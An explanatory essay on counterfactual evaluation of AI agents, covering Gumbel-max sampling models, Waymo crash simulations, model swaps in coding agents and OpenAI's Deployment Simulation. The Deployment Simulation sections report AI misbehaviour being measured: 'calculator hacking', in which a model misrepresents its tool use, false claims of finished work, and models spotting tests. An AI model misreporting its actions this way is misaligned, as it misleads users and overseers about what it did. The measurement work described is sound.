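A language model computes a probability for each option, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, makes the random choice. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a causal model of random choices based on a known sampling method called Gumbel-max:

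1. Take the logarithm of each option's probability.
2. Add a separate random number to each one. This noise is g = −log(−log u), where u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Choose the option with the largest total.

This noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes each option win with exactly its assigned probability. The prompt affects the probabilities but not the noise, so the noise can serve as the background factors in Pearl's three steps. The tester first infers the noise from the observed choice, most simply by drawing many sets of noise and discarding those in which "ask" doesn't win. The tester then replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, adds the same noise and sees which option wins.

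Two sets of noise that both fit the observed choice can lead to different answers:

| | Refuse | Ask | Act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of noise | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.90 | |
| Total with the old prompt | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.71 | Ask |
| Total with the new prompt | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.02 | Ask |
| Second set of noise | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| Total with the old prompt | −0.49 | −0.20 | −0.41 | Ask |
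| Total with the new prompt | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.28 | Act |

The edit doubles the probability of acting, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to that option's total. It does not change the total for asking, and it lowers the total for refusing. So the agent switches to acting only if asking led acting by less than 0.69 before the edit, and it never switches to refusing.

The chance of a switch has an exact formula. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit, the chance that option i wins both times is

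1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ).

The probability that the agent asks with both prompts is 1/(5/3 + 1 + 4/3) = 1/4. It asks 30% of the time with the old prompt, so if it asked in a particular run, there is a 0.25/0.30 = 83% chance that it would also have asked with the new prompt and a 17% chance that it would have acted.

### The same probabilities from a different sampler

A common alternative sampler lines the options up from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the option where a single random number falls. In the order refuse, ask, act, "ask" covers 0.5 to 0.8 before the edit and 0.3 to 0.6 after it. The agent asked, so the number was between 0.5 and 0.8. After the edit, a third of that range is still "ask" and the rest is "act", so with this sampler there is a 33% chance that the agent would have asked and a 67% chance that it would have acted.

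The order of the options matters too. If "ask" came first or last, and the edit didn't change the order, the agent would certainly have asked again.

The table shows what would have happened in 100 typical runs with the old prompt if they had used the new one. In the fresh rerun, the second choice is independent of the first.

| With the old prompt | Fresh rerun | Gumbel-max | One uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
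| 50 refused | 15 refuse, 15 ask, 20 act | 30 refuse, 5 ask, 15 act | 30 refuse, 20 ask |
| 30 asked | 9 refuse, 9 ask, 12 act | 25 ask, 5 act | 10 ask, 20 act |
| 20 acted | 6 refuse, 6 ask, 8 act | 20 act | 20 act |
| Total | 30 refuse, 30 ask, 40 act | 30 refuse, 30 ask, 40 act | 30 refuse, 30 ask, 40 act |

The totals are identical, so the tester can't find out which column is right, however many times they run either prompt. The two models of web search posed the same problem, because both fitted every experiment but gave different answers about a single run. Without an assumption about the sampler, the chance that this run would have ended in a payment could be anything from 0% to 100%.

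Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can change to an alternative only if the edit multiplies the alternative's probability by more than it multiplies that of the observed outcome. They show what can happen without this property using four outcomes, whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the second outcome occurred. With one uniform draw over the outcomes in order, the third would have occurred instead, although the change made the third less likely and left the second as likely as before. If the third and fourth outcomes swap places in the order, the fourth would have occurred.

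Stability rules out that first answer, which most people would probably find odd. But stability is an intuition about what counts as the same luck, and no data can confirm it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies Gumbel-max to language models and defends it mainly on the grounds that researchers have long used models of this kind to describe human choices. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) also uses Gumbel-max, but cites later work which argues that stability suits only some applications and sometimes permits the kind of answer it was meant to exclude.

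### When the tester controls the sampler

A tester who can read the sampler's code doesn't have to assume the mechanism. If the tester also saved the noise from the original run, they don't have to infer it. In the refund example, they would know whether the noise was the first set or the second, so the answer would be "ask" or "act" instead of probabilities of 83% and 17%.

Chatzi and colleagues do this with two small models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and makes a random choice at each one. Their sampler uses Gumbel-max and saves the state of the random-number generator at every token, which takes little memory. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer the noise from the finished text, so they can only sample from the counterfactuals that are possible given that text.

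In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the saved noise, it matched the original word for word for a while but ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything. The noise was the same, so the new name must have caused the different ending, even though a reader might think the name irrelevant.

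They also changed one token in each of a large set of answers to users' questions and compared 4,000 rewritten answers with the originals. Reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, both with the Gumbel-max sampler and with one that used a single uniform draw per token. The uniform-draw text differed more from the original than the Gumbel-max text did, so the choice of sampler measurably affects the results in practice.

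A tester who has saved the random stream must still decide how to match its noise to the tokens. As with a restored snapshot, reusing the seed isn't enough when the model restarts partway through its answer, so Chatzi and colleagues match noise to tokens by position. But if the edit makes the model add one token early on, every later token gets the noise originally used for the one after it. A tester could reasonably match noise differently, for example by giving each of the agent's decisions its own noise.

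### Meanings instead of words

For an agent, the exact words often matter less than the action they produce. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent playing a text adventure by picking numbered options. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The tester then asks what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to confront the animal. Inferring noise for the token "2" makes "2" more likely in the new scene, so the method predicts that an agent that hid from the bear is more likely to confront the lion.

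Their solution is to add a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the chance factors behind the observed meaning, ignoring which token expressed it.
2. Use them to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions available there, favouring those with a likely meaning.

This needs only samples from the model, so it works with a model that the tester can't look inside. The meanings can come from human labels, a trained classifier or another language model.

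Pona and colleagues compared their method with the token-level method on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of biographies with the token-level method and in 4% with theirs. In a test with Reddit comments, using the same model, they changed the last word of the prompt. The main emotion differed in 32% of cases with the token-level method and in 2% with theirs.

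These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the method deliberately carries the profession over from the original and the score is higher when the profession stays the same. If the adjustment really would have turned a surgeon into a nurse, the correct counterfactual would count as an error. Ravfogel and colleagues report such changes as side effects of a change aimed at gender. Because the method holds professions steady, it is poorly suited to testing for side effects on them.

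The question therefore depends partly on which meanings are chosen. For the refund agent, "cautious" could cover both refusing and asking, or asking could be its own category. The two versions may give different answers for the same run.

### When the environment is random too

An agent's tools and surroundings have their own noise, which the tester usually can't save. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* deals with this problem in a system where a language model configures a mobile-phone base station from an operator's written request and then reports how the network performed. The operator wants to know what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

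The method keeps the language model's noise, which the Gumbel-max sampler records, and estimates the 5G network's noise with a neural network trained on a simulator. It then reruns the model and the simulator with the new request. The test used Llama 3 8B-Instruct and an emulated 5G network. The correct answer came from running the emulator with the new request and the original random seed. In 92 of 100 cases, GPT-4 judged the counterfactual report closer to this answer than reports from reruns with fresh noise. The method's average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a rerun on the emulator with fresh noise.

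One estimate can still be wrong, so the paper adds a procedure called conformal counterfactual generation, which produces a set of possible reports. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate ε and a risk δ. On cases where the correct answer is known, the procedure tries different rules for which reports to accept and when to stop generating them, and it keeps only the rules that pass a statistical test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set will contain an acceptable report in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases. If no rule passes, the procedure returns nothing.

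With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that the calibration produces a rule that fails in more than one case in ten. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate simulator, but with a crude simulator the procedure has to generate more reports before it finds a good one.

It does have other conditions, and they are demanding:

- New cases must resemble the calibration cases. The experiments used 150 cases for calibration, all of them requests to change settings such as the number of phones or the traffic load.
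- The tester must know the true counterfactual for each calibration case. The researchers could rerun their emulator with the same seed, but nobody can do that with a live network.
- Someone has to define an acceptable report. Here a language model decided, so the guarantee is only as good as its judgement.
- The failure rate is an average over cases. It doesn't give the probability that the set for one particular run is right.

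The second condition also involves an implicit choice, similar to the choice of how to match noise to tokens. If the new request adds three phones to the network, the emulator may assign the same seed's random numbers to different events, and the "true" counterfactual then depends on how the emulator was programmed.

### When average rates are enough

A company deciding whether to adopt the new prompt needs only to know how often the agent will pay claims that have no delivery record. Every column of the table gives 40% for that rate, and fresh reruns measure it without any assumption about noise.

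Estimating average effects on groups doesn't require single-run answers either. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records, then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise the same. The invented income stayed the same or fell for most men who became women, and stayed the same or rose for most women who became men. The original records would not have revealed this, because men and women had the same median income. But a tester who wanted only the average effect of sex on income could have estimated it with fresh noise.

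The action probabilities alone don't determine how many runs an edit changes. In the refund example, they show only that the new prompt changes at least 20 runs out of 100. With the noise held fixed, it changes 25 under Gumbel-max and 40 under the single uniform draw. A fresh rerun with the new prompt gives a different action from the original in 68 runs. Most of that difference is chance, since a rerun with the old prompt would differ in 62. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* removes this kind of chance variation when comparing two models by giving both the same random draws.

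 That paper (2025) illustrates the method with two Llama models, one about eight times the size of the other.

An evaluator needs a single-run answer when the conclusion is about one case. For example, a customer who lost money may ask whether the agent would have paid under the old prompt. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a patient must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the doctor's mistake. In such a dispute, 17% and 67% could lead to opposite verdicts, so the evaluator should find out how the sampler works or report the answer under several samplers.

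Single-run answers can also help a reviewer decide which cases to read, even if they are unreliable. Oberst and Sontag prove that, if the model is right, the counterfactual results for individual cases average out to the new policy's expected result. A reviewer can therefore split the predicted gain from a new policy among the recorded cases and read those with the largest differences.

They tried this on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A new treatment policy looked better than the existing one on both the standard and counterfactual estimates, but it was worse. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model wrongly predicted a quick recovery because it had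 no variable for blood sugar. A doctor could discover this error by reading the patient's record, which the counterfactual analysis had flagged.

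## Putting a different agent into a recorded situation

Replacing the agent is a bigger change than rewording its prompt. Suppose the refund agent asked a customer for evidence, received a photograph of an empty doorstep and then paid, and a reviewer wants to know what a cheaper model would have done with the same claim. If the cheaper model also asks for evidence, the reviewer can show it the photograph. If it refuses the claim straight away, the reviewer can't use the photograph, because the customer sent it in reply to a request for evidence, and the log doesn't record how the customer would have replied to a refusal.

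Once the new agent does something different, the reviewer has to work out which later events depend causally on the agent's choice. The reviewer can reuse logged events that don't, such as the courier's delivery record, but has to regenerate the rest using, for example, a simulator, a model that plays the customer, or a live system.

### Waymo's simulated crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of this kind in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They started from the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records, crashes on roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and crashes involving vehicles unlike Waymo's. In simulations of the remaining 72 crashes, they replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving system. They could replace either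 driver in 19 of the crashes, so they ran 91 simulations in total.

The initiator of a crash was whoever made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. The responder was the road user who had to react.

| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

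The human initiators had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lanes. Waymo's system got a perfect score in their place by not making those mistakes, and it never had to brake or swerve urgently, so the score is less impressive than it sounds. A sample of fatal human crashes also leaves out every journey that a human completed safely but the system might not have. The test could therefore reveal many improvements over human drivers but few new kinds of mistake by the system.

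In the simulations, the other road user followed their reconstructed path and did not react, even if the real person had braked. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption cautious, because people often brake or swerve before a crash. It also meant they did not have to model a second driver.

Besides replacing the driver, the engineers changed only the timing, so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. Waymo's system keeps to the speed limit, so without this change, if it had replaced a speeding driver at the same point on the road, it could have reached the junction later and missed the other car by luck. The simulations therefore show how the system would have handled a similar conflict, rather than what would have happened if it had been driving that day. This is a better test of driving because it gives no credit for lucky timing.

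The driving software and the simulator both vary a little from run to run, so the engineers ran each case five times and reported the worst result. The five results differed only slightly. But each case relied on a single reconstruction of the crash, so the differences between runs don't reflect uncertainty about what the people involved actually did.

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the replaced car from behind. One car was waiting at a red light, one was setting off after the light turned green, and one was travelling at a steady speed. The question "Would Waymo's system have avoided this crash?" has a definite answer of no in all three cases. The outcome didn't depend on which of the two drivers was in the car. Another driver might still have avoided the third crash by watching the mirror and changing lanes.

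An estimate of how many fatal crashes the system would prevent should include these cases, because they would still happen, but a comparison of the two drivers can leave them out. Leaving them out raises the system's score as responder from 82% to 89% (32 of 36). Waymo announced that its system had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

All the researchers worked for Waymo, which sells rides in these cars and so had an interest in the result. They also used Waymo's simulator. An outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. This is a good safeguard against bias in the reconstructions, but not in the timing rules or the simulator.

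### An attentive driver for comparison

Police reported that many of the drivers in fatal crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's system with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. They acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently.

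As responder, Waymo's system had avoided 20 of the 39 crashes without urgent braking or steering, and another three were the rear-end cases. The comparison covers the remaining 16, of which Waymo's system prevented 12 and the model driver prevented 10. Across all 16, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

Waymo's system drove until the conflict began, and then the model driver took over, so both faced the emergency at the same place and speed. This isolates the emergency reaction, much as a fork isolates one step of an agent's run. It doesn't show how an attentive person would have driven from the beginning. Such a person might have stayed out of some of the 16 conflicts, or got into some of the 20 that Waymo's system avoided by ordinary careful driving. In one case, the model driver's crash was slightly more dangerous than the real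 one, because Waymo's system had approached at the speed limit while the human driver had been going a little slower.

### Results from the road

Waymo's crash data from real roads reflects how other drivers actually reacted to its cars, so nobody has to assume those reactions. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer, which implies that it recorded about 3 such crashes and expected about 58 from human drivers.

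The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on previously mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

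*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 56.7 million miles in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersection crashes were also the most common type in the 2021 simulations, and Waymo's system avoided most of them. The road results are consistent with the simulations, but they compare average rates, so they can't confirm what would have happened in any particular crash. The comparison is also fair only if the human benchmark covers similar driving.

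### Swapping the model in a coding agent

A simulated car chase across a junction lasts a few seconds, and the other car's path can plausibly stay fixed for that long. An agent's log is harder to reuse because much of it records responses to the agent's own actions. If the new agent opens a different file, the next log entry still shows the contents of the file the original agent opened.

Companies have a reason to try anyway. Giving some steps of a task to a cheaper model can save money, and combining logs from the two models is the quickest way to estimate the effect. Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* (August 2026) measures how quickly such logs go out of date.

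The agents fixed real software bugs, with a limit of 50 steps. One used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the other used one with 14 billion. Gonuguntla restored recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue. In matching placebo (control) runs, the original model continued from the same point.

A logged state counted as valid until the continuation issued its first different command.

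| Swap | When | Logged states still valid after the swap | Still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 30% of the way through | 3% | 27% |
| Small model to large | 70% of the way through | 34% | 63% |
| Large model to small | 30% of the way through | 8% | 74% |
| Large model to small | 70% of the way through | 39% | 86% |

This measure is strict because it compares the exact text of commands. If the new model lists the same files with a slightly different command, every later state counts as invalid, even though the agent has learned the same thing. The figures overstate how much of the log is useless, but a tester who reuses the log has no simple way to tell harmless differences from important ones.

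A second problem is that both models often departed from their own recorded runs in the controls. Gonuguntla ran them at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token every time and should remove chance. The small model still departed in 90% to 96% of the controls, and the large one in 50% to 53%. The models used different compressed number formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the small model's variation to the way the software served it. The clearest evidence that swapping itself matters is therefore the early swap from the large model to the small one, which cut the valid share from 74% to 8%.

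Gonuguntla then checked whether logs could at least predict the final result of a swap, using the new model's recorded result from doing the same task alone. This prediction matched the real result 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The original models solved 0% to 3% of the tasks.

Predictions from the logs were wrong for all three swapped runs that succeeded, and for two that were predicted to succeed but failed. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, with three errors instead of five.

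Five cases are too few to estimate how often log-based predictions fail. When successes are this rare, a prediction with no skill will usually miss them all, and a fairly good one might too. A swap changed whether the agent solved the task in five forks, while none of the 359 controls did, which is some evidence that swaps changed results. But those five forks came from only three tasks. Stronger agents might reach the same fix by different commands, and logs could then still predict their success.

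### Reweighting the log

Importance weighting is a more careful way to use old logs. The tester leaves each recorded run as it is, but gives more weight to the runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. The weight for one action is

w = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

Adding the line about settling claims quickly to the refund agent's prompt changed its rates of refusing, asking for evidence and paying from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%. Each recorded refusal therefore gets a weight of 0.6, each request for evidence a weight of 1, and each payment a weight of 2. Suppose a payment loses $20 on average and the other actions lose nothing. The average loss in the old log is $4 per claim. The weighted average is $8, so the tester has found, without using the new prompt on a live claim, that it would lose an average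 of $8 per claim.

Like fresh reruns, weighting gives only an average, and it works only if the old agent sometimes took each action that the new one would take. For example, if the old agent had never paid, we could not estimate what payments cost by weighting its records.

Long runs cause a more serious problem because the weights for each step multiply. If the new agent is 20% more likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If it is 20% less likely, the weight is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. A few runs can then determine the whole average.

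How bad this gets depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose the old agent chose evenly between two actions at each step:

- If the new agent chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the average squared weight is 1.04 per step, and 1.04⁵⁰ is about 7. A thousand recorded runs are then worth about 140 fresh ones.
- If the new agent chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, the average squared weight is 1.36 per step, and 1.36⁵⁰ is nearly 5 million. Even a million recorded runs are then worth less than one fresh run.

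Real model swaps can be much larger changes than either of these. In about three-quarters of Gonuguntla's early swaps, the next command was different. Language models also act by writing text, so the old model may have given almost no probability to the exact command that the new one would write. At temperature zero, the method fails because the new agent has only one possible action at each step, so any recorded run that contains a different action gets a weight of zero.

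Statisticians can reduce the variation by adding a learned model that predicts how well a run will end from each state, but this introduces bias if the model is wrong. Gonuguntla argues that the only way to check such an estimate for agents is to fork some runs and continue them.

### Replaying a single response

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, avoids much of the problem by stopping after one response. The aim is to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before the company releases it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

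1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep the prefix up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use a language model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
5. After the release, count them in the same way in real conversations and compare the rates.

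Everything in the prefix happened before the new model's response, so the tester doesn't have to treat any logged event as a reaction to something the new model wrote. The tester also doesn't need to know what the user would have done next, because a lie about having used a tool, for example, counts as misbehaviour whether or not the user believes it.

The method leaves out whatever develops over several turns. Suppose a model gives in to harmful requests only after a user has argued with it at length. The simulation can detect this only from prefixes that already contain such an argument, and in those the user was responding to the old model. The new model might have ended the argument sooner or made it worse. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but that may not hold for every kind of misbehaviour. The method also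 doesn't capture how people change their behaviour once they have used the new model.

Using real conversations also makes a model less likely to label a conversation as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of finished work. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

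They also checked whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common, and compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

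This gap partly reflects how Williams and colleagues scored ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change after any of the three later releases, and all three predictions counted as wrong. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. When small changes are included, they are 20 and 16 of 27. The full set is closer to a developer's situation, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

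A simpler baseline was harder for the forecasts to outperform. It assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than this baseline on average, but the data didn't support it (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would normally count as support). The simulation was more accurate than the baseline on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

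Williams and colleagues made some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered a first set in March 2026 and a revised set in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the test data. They later corrected two errors in the baselines. Both corrections made their method look worse by comparison, which is some reason to trust the reporting.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

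Deployment Simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated responses would have found it before that release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the period, so the evidence that the method can find new problems comes from one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The same automated graders labelled both the simulated and the real responses, so a forecast could be accurate even if the graders were wrong about what counts as misbehaviour.

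### Finding the source of the errors

To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues ran a same-model control in which GPT-5.4 wrote new responses in its own recorded conversations. The model and the conversations were unchanged, so any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these responses with those GPT-5.4 wrote in GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of using an older model's prefixes.

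The largest errors in this study came from restoring the environment imperfectly. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that most of this error came from generating responses with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Using conversations with an older model did less damage, but that might not be true after a larger change in what a model can do, since people might start using it for different tasks.

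Tools make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes one response, so the divergence Gonuguntla measured can happen within that response. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm the developers want to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' replies. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network services. A judge model was then given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50%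 expected from guessing.

A realistic reply can still be wrong. If the simulator reports that code passed tests that it would have failed, the agent may leave a bug it would otherwise have fixed, and the judge may not detect the error. The researchers also adjusted the simulator over several rounds to fool this judge, though they strengthened the judge as well. A better check was to simulate GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as only just within the margin of error.

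Testers outside OpenAI can't use its private logs, but they can apply the method to public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts like these can separate common problems from rare ones, but a tester couldn't reliably use them to tell whether a problem's rate had doubled.

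The company with the refund agent could use the one-response method to estimate how often a cheaper model would pay a refund without checking the order. To estimate the losses over whole conversations, the company would have to let the cheaper model finish some of them, with a simulated customer or in a small live trial. If it simulates the customer, it should also run the current model from the same starting points and check that the simulated losses match the real ones.

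## Outcomes that depend on the agent's policy but not on its act

A replay can usually keep everything that happened before the agent acted, but this is less straightforward if someone had already responded to a prediction of what the agent would do. Suppose a fraudster reads online that the refund agent never checks orders, and so files a false claim. The agent's handling of the claim cannot affect whether the fraudster sent it. But if the company had used an agent known to check every order, the fraudster might never have sent the claim.

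### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

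Suppose a log shows that an agent one-boxed and found the million. What would it have won if it had taken both?

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, model such cases by giving the agent's policy its own variable. The policy affects both the act and the prediction, but the act doesn't affect the prediction. A tester can therefore intervene in two places. If they replace the recorded act, the opaque box is already full and the agent gets $1,001,000. If they give the agent a two-boxing policy before the prediction, the predictor will usually leave the box empty, and the agent wins an average of

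0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Both figures are correct answers, but to different queries. The first is also for a single run, while the second is an average. The table shows these two differences separately. It assumes that the original agent has a one-boxing policy and that whether the predictor makes a mistake doesn't depend on the policy.

| What the tester changes | Winnings in this run | Average over new runs |
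|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| The act, after the prediction | $1,001,000 | $991,000 |
| The policy, before the prediction | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The $1,000 in the last row comes from Pearl's abduction step. The predictor was right in this run, so with the same background factors it would also have been right about a two-boxer.

The million therefore depends causally on the agent's policy but not on its act, so we must specify which of the two "choice" means before we can say whether the outcome depends on the agent's choice.

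When the agent is software, the predictor can run a copy of it. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that do this. One of them gives the agent a reward of +1 if it would have acted the same way had all its earlier rewards been zero, and −1 if it would not.

### Three theories of what the agent should do

Philosophers mostly disagree about which kind of dependence should guide the agent while it is deciding.

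Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the idea that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. If the opaque box is full with probability p, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent should take both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would give the same advice whether it was full or empty.

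The obvious objection is that agents who reason this way usually leave with only $1,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) replied that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. He hoped to show that both sides must accept this reply, since a predictor could reward irrationality under anyone's definition. But promising a million for a choice that is irrational under the evidential theory makes that choice rational under the same theory. Lewis therefore concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

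In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) raise a harder case. Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he chooses. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin, whose toss Death can't predict, and choosing by coin toss would give him a 50% chance of survival. Causal decision theory has him treat Death's location as independent of his choice, so one of the cities must already offer at least a 50% chance of survival. He therefore doesn't buy the coin, even though he knows that he will die without it. Lewis's reply doesn't help, because the man could have bought the coin.

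Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had performed. An agent would expect $990,000 on learning that it had one-boxed and $11,000 on learning that it had two-boxed, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Agents that follow the theory get rich in this problem. Applying it also takes less knowledge of causes, because an agent can estimate these averages by watching similar agents, without any experiment.

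The main objection is that an act can be good news without doing any good. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

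Once she has the letter, paying would be a sign that the house is clear, so according to evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying doesn't remove termites. If 1% of houses have them, a woman who would refuse loses an average of $10,000. A woman who would pay has the same termite losses and also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house is clear, for an average loss of $10,990.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output with the best results wherever anyone computes that function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so its prediction varies with the output, whereas the presence of termites in the XOR blackmail problem does not. An agent following the theory therefore takes one box and refuses to pay the blackmailer, which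 gives the better average result in both cases.

Functional decision theory has a counterintuitive consequence when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that follows the theory and sees the million still leaves the $1,000 in the first box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents disposed to do so nearly always find the second box full.

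A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to determine from data what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find this out.

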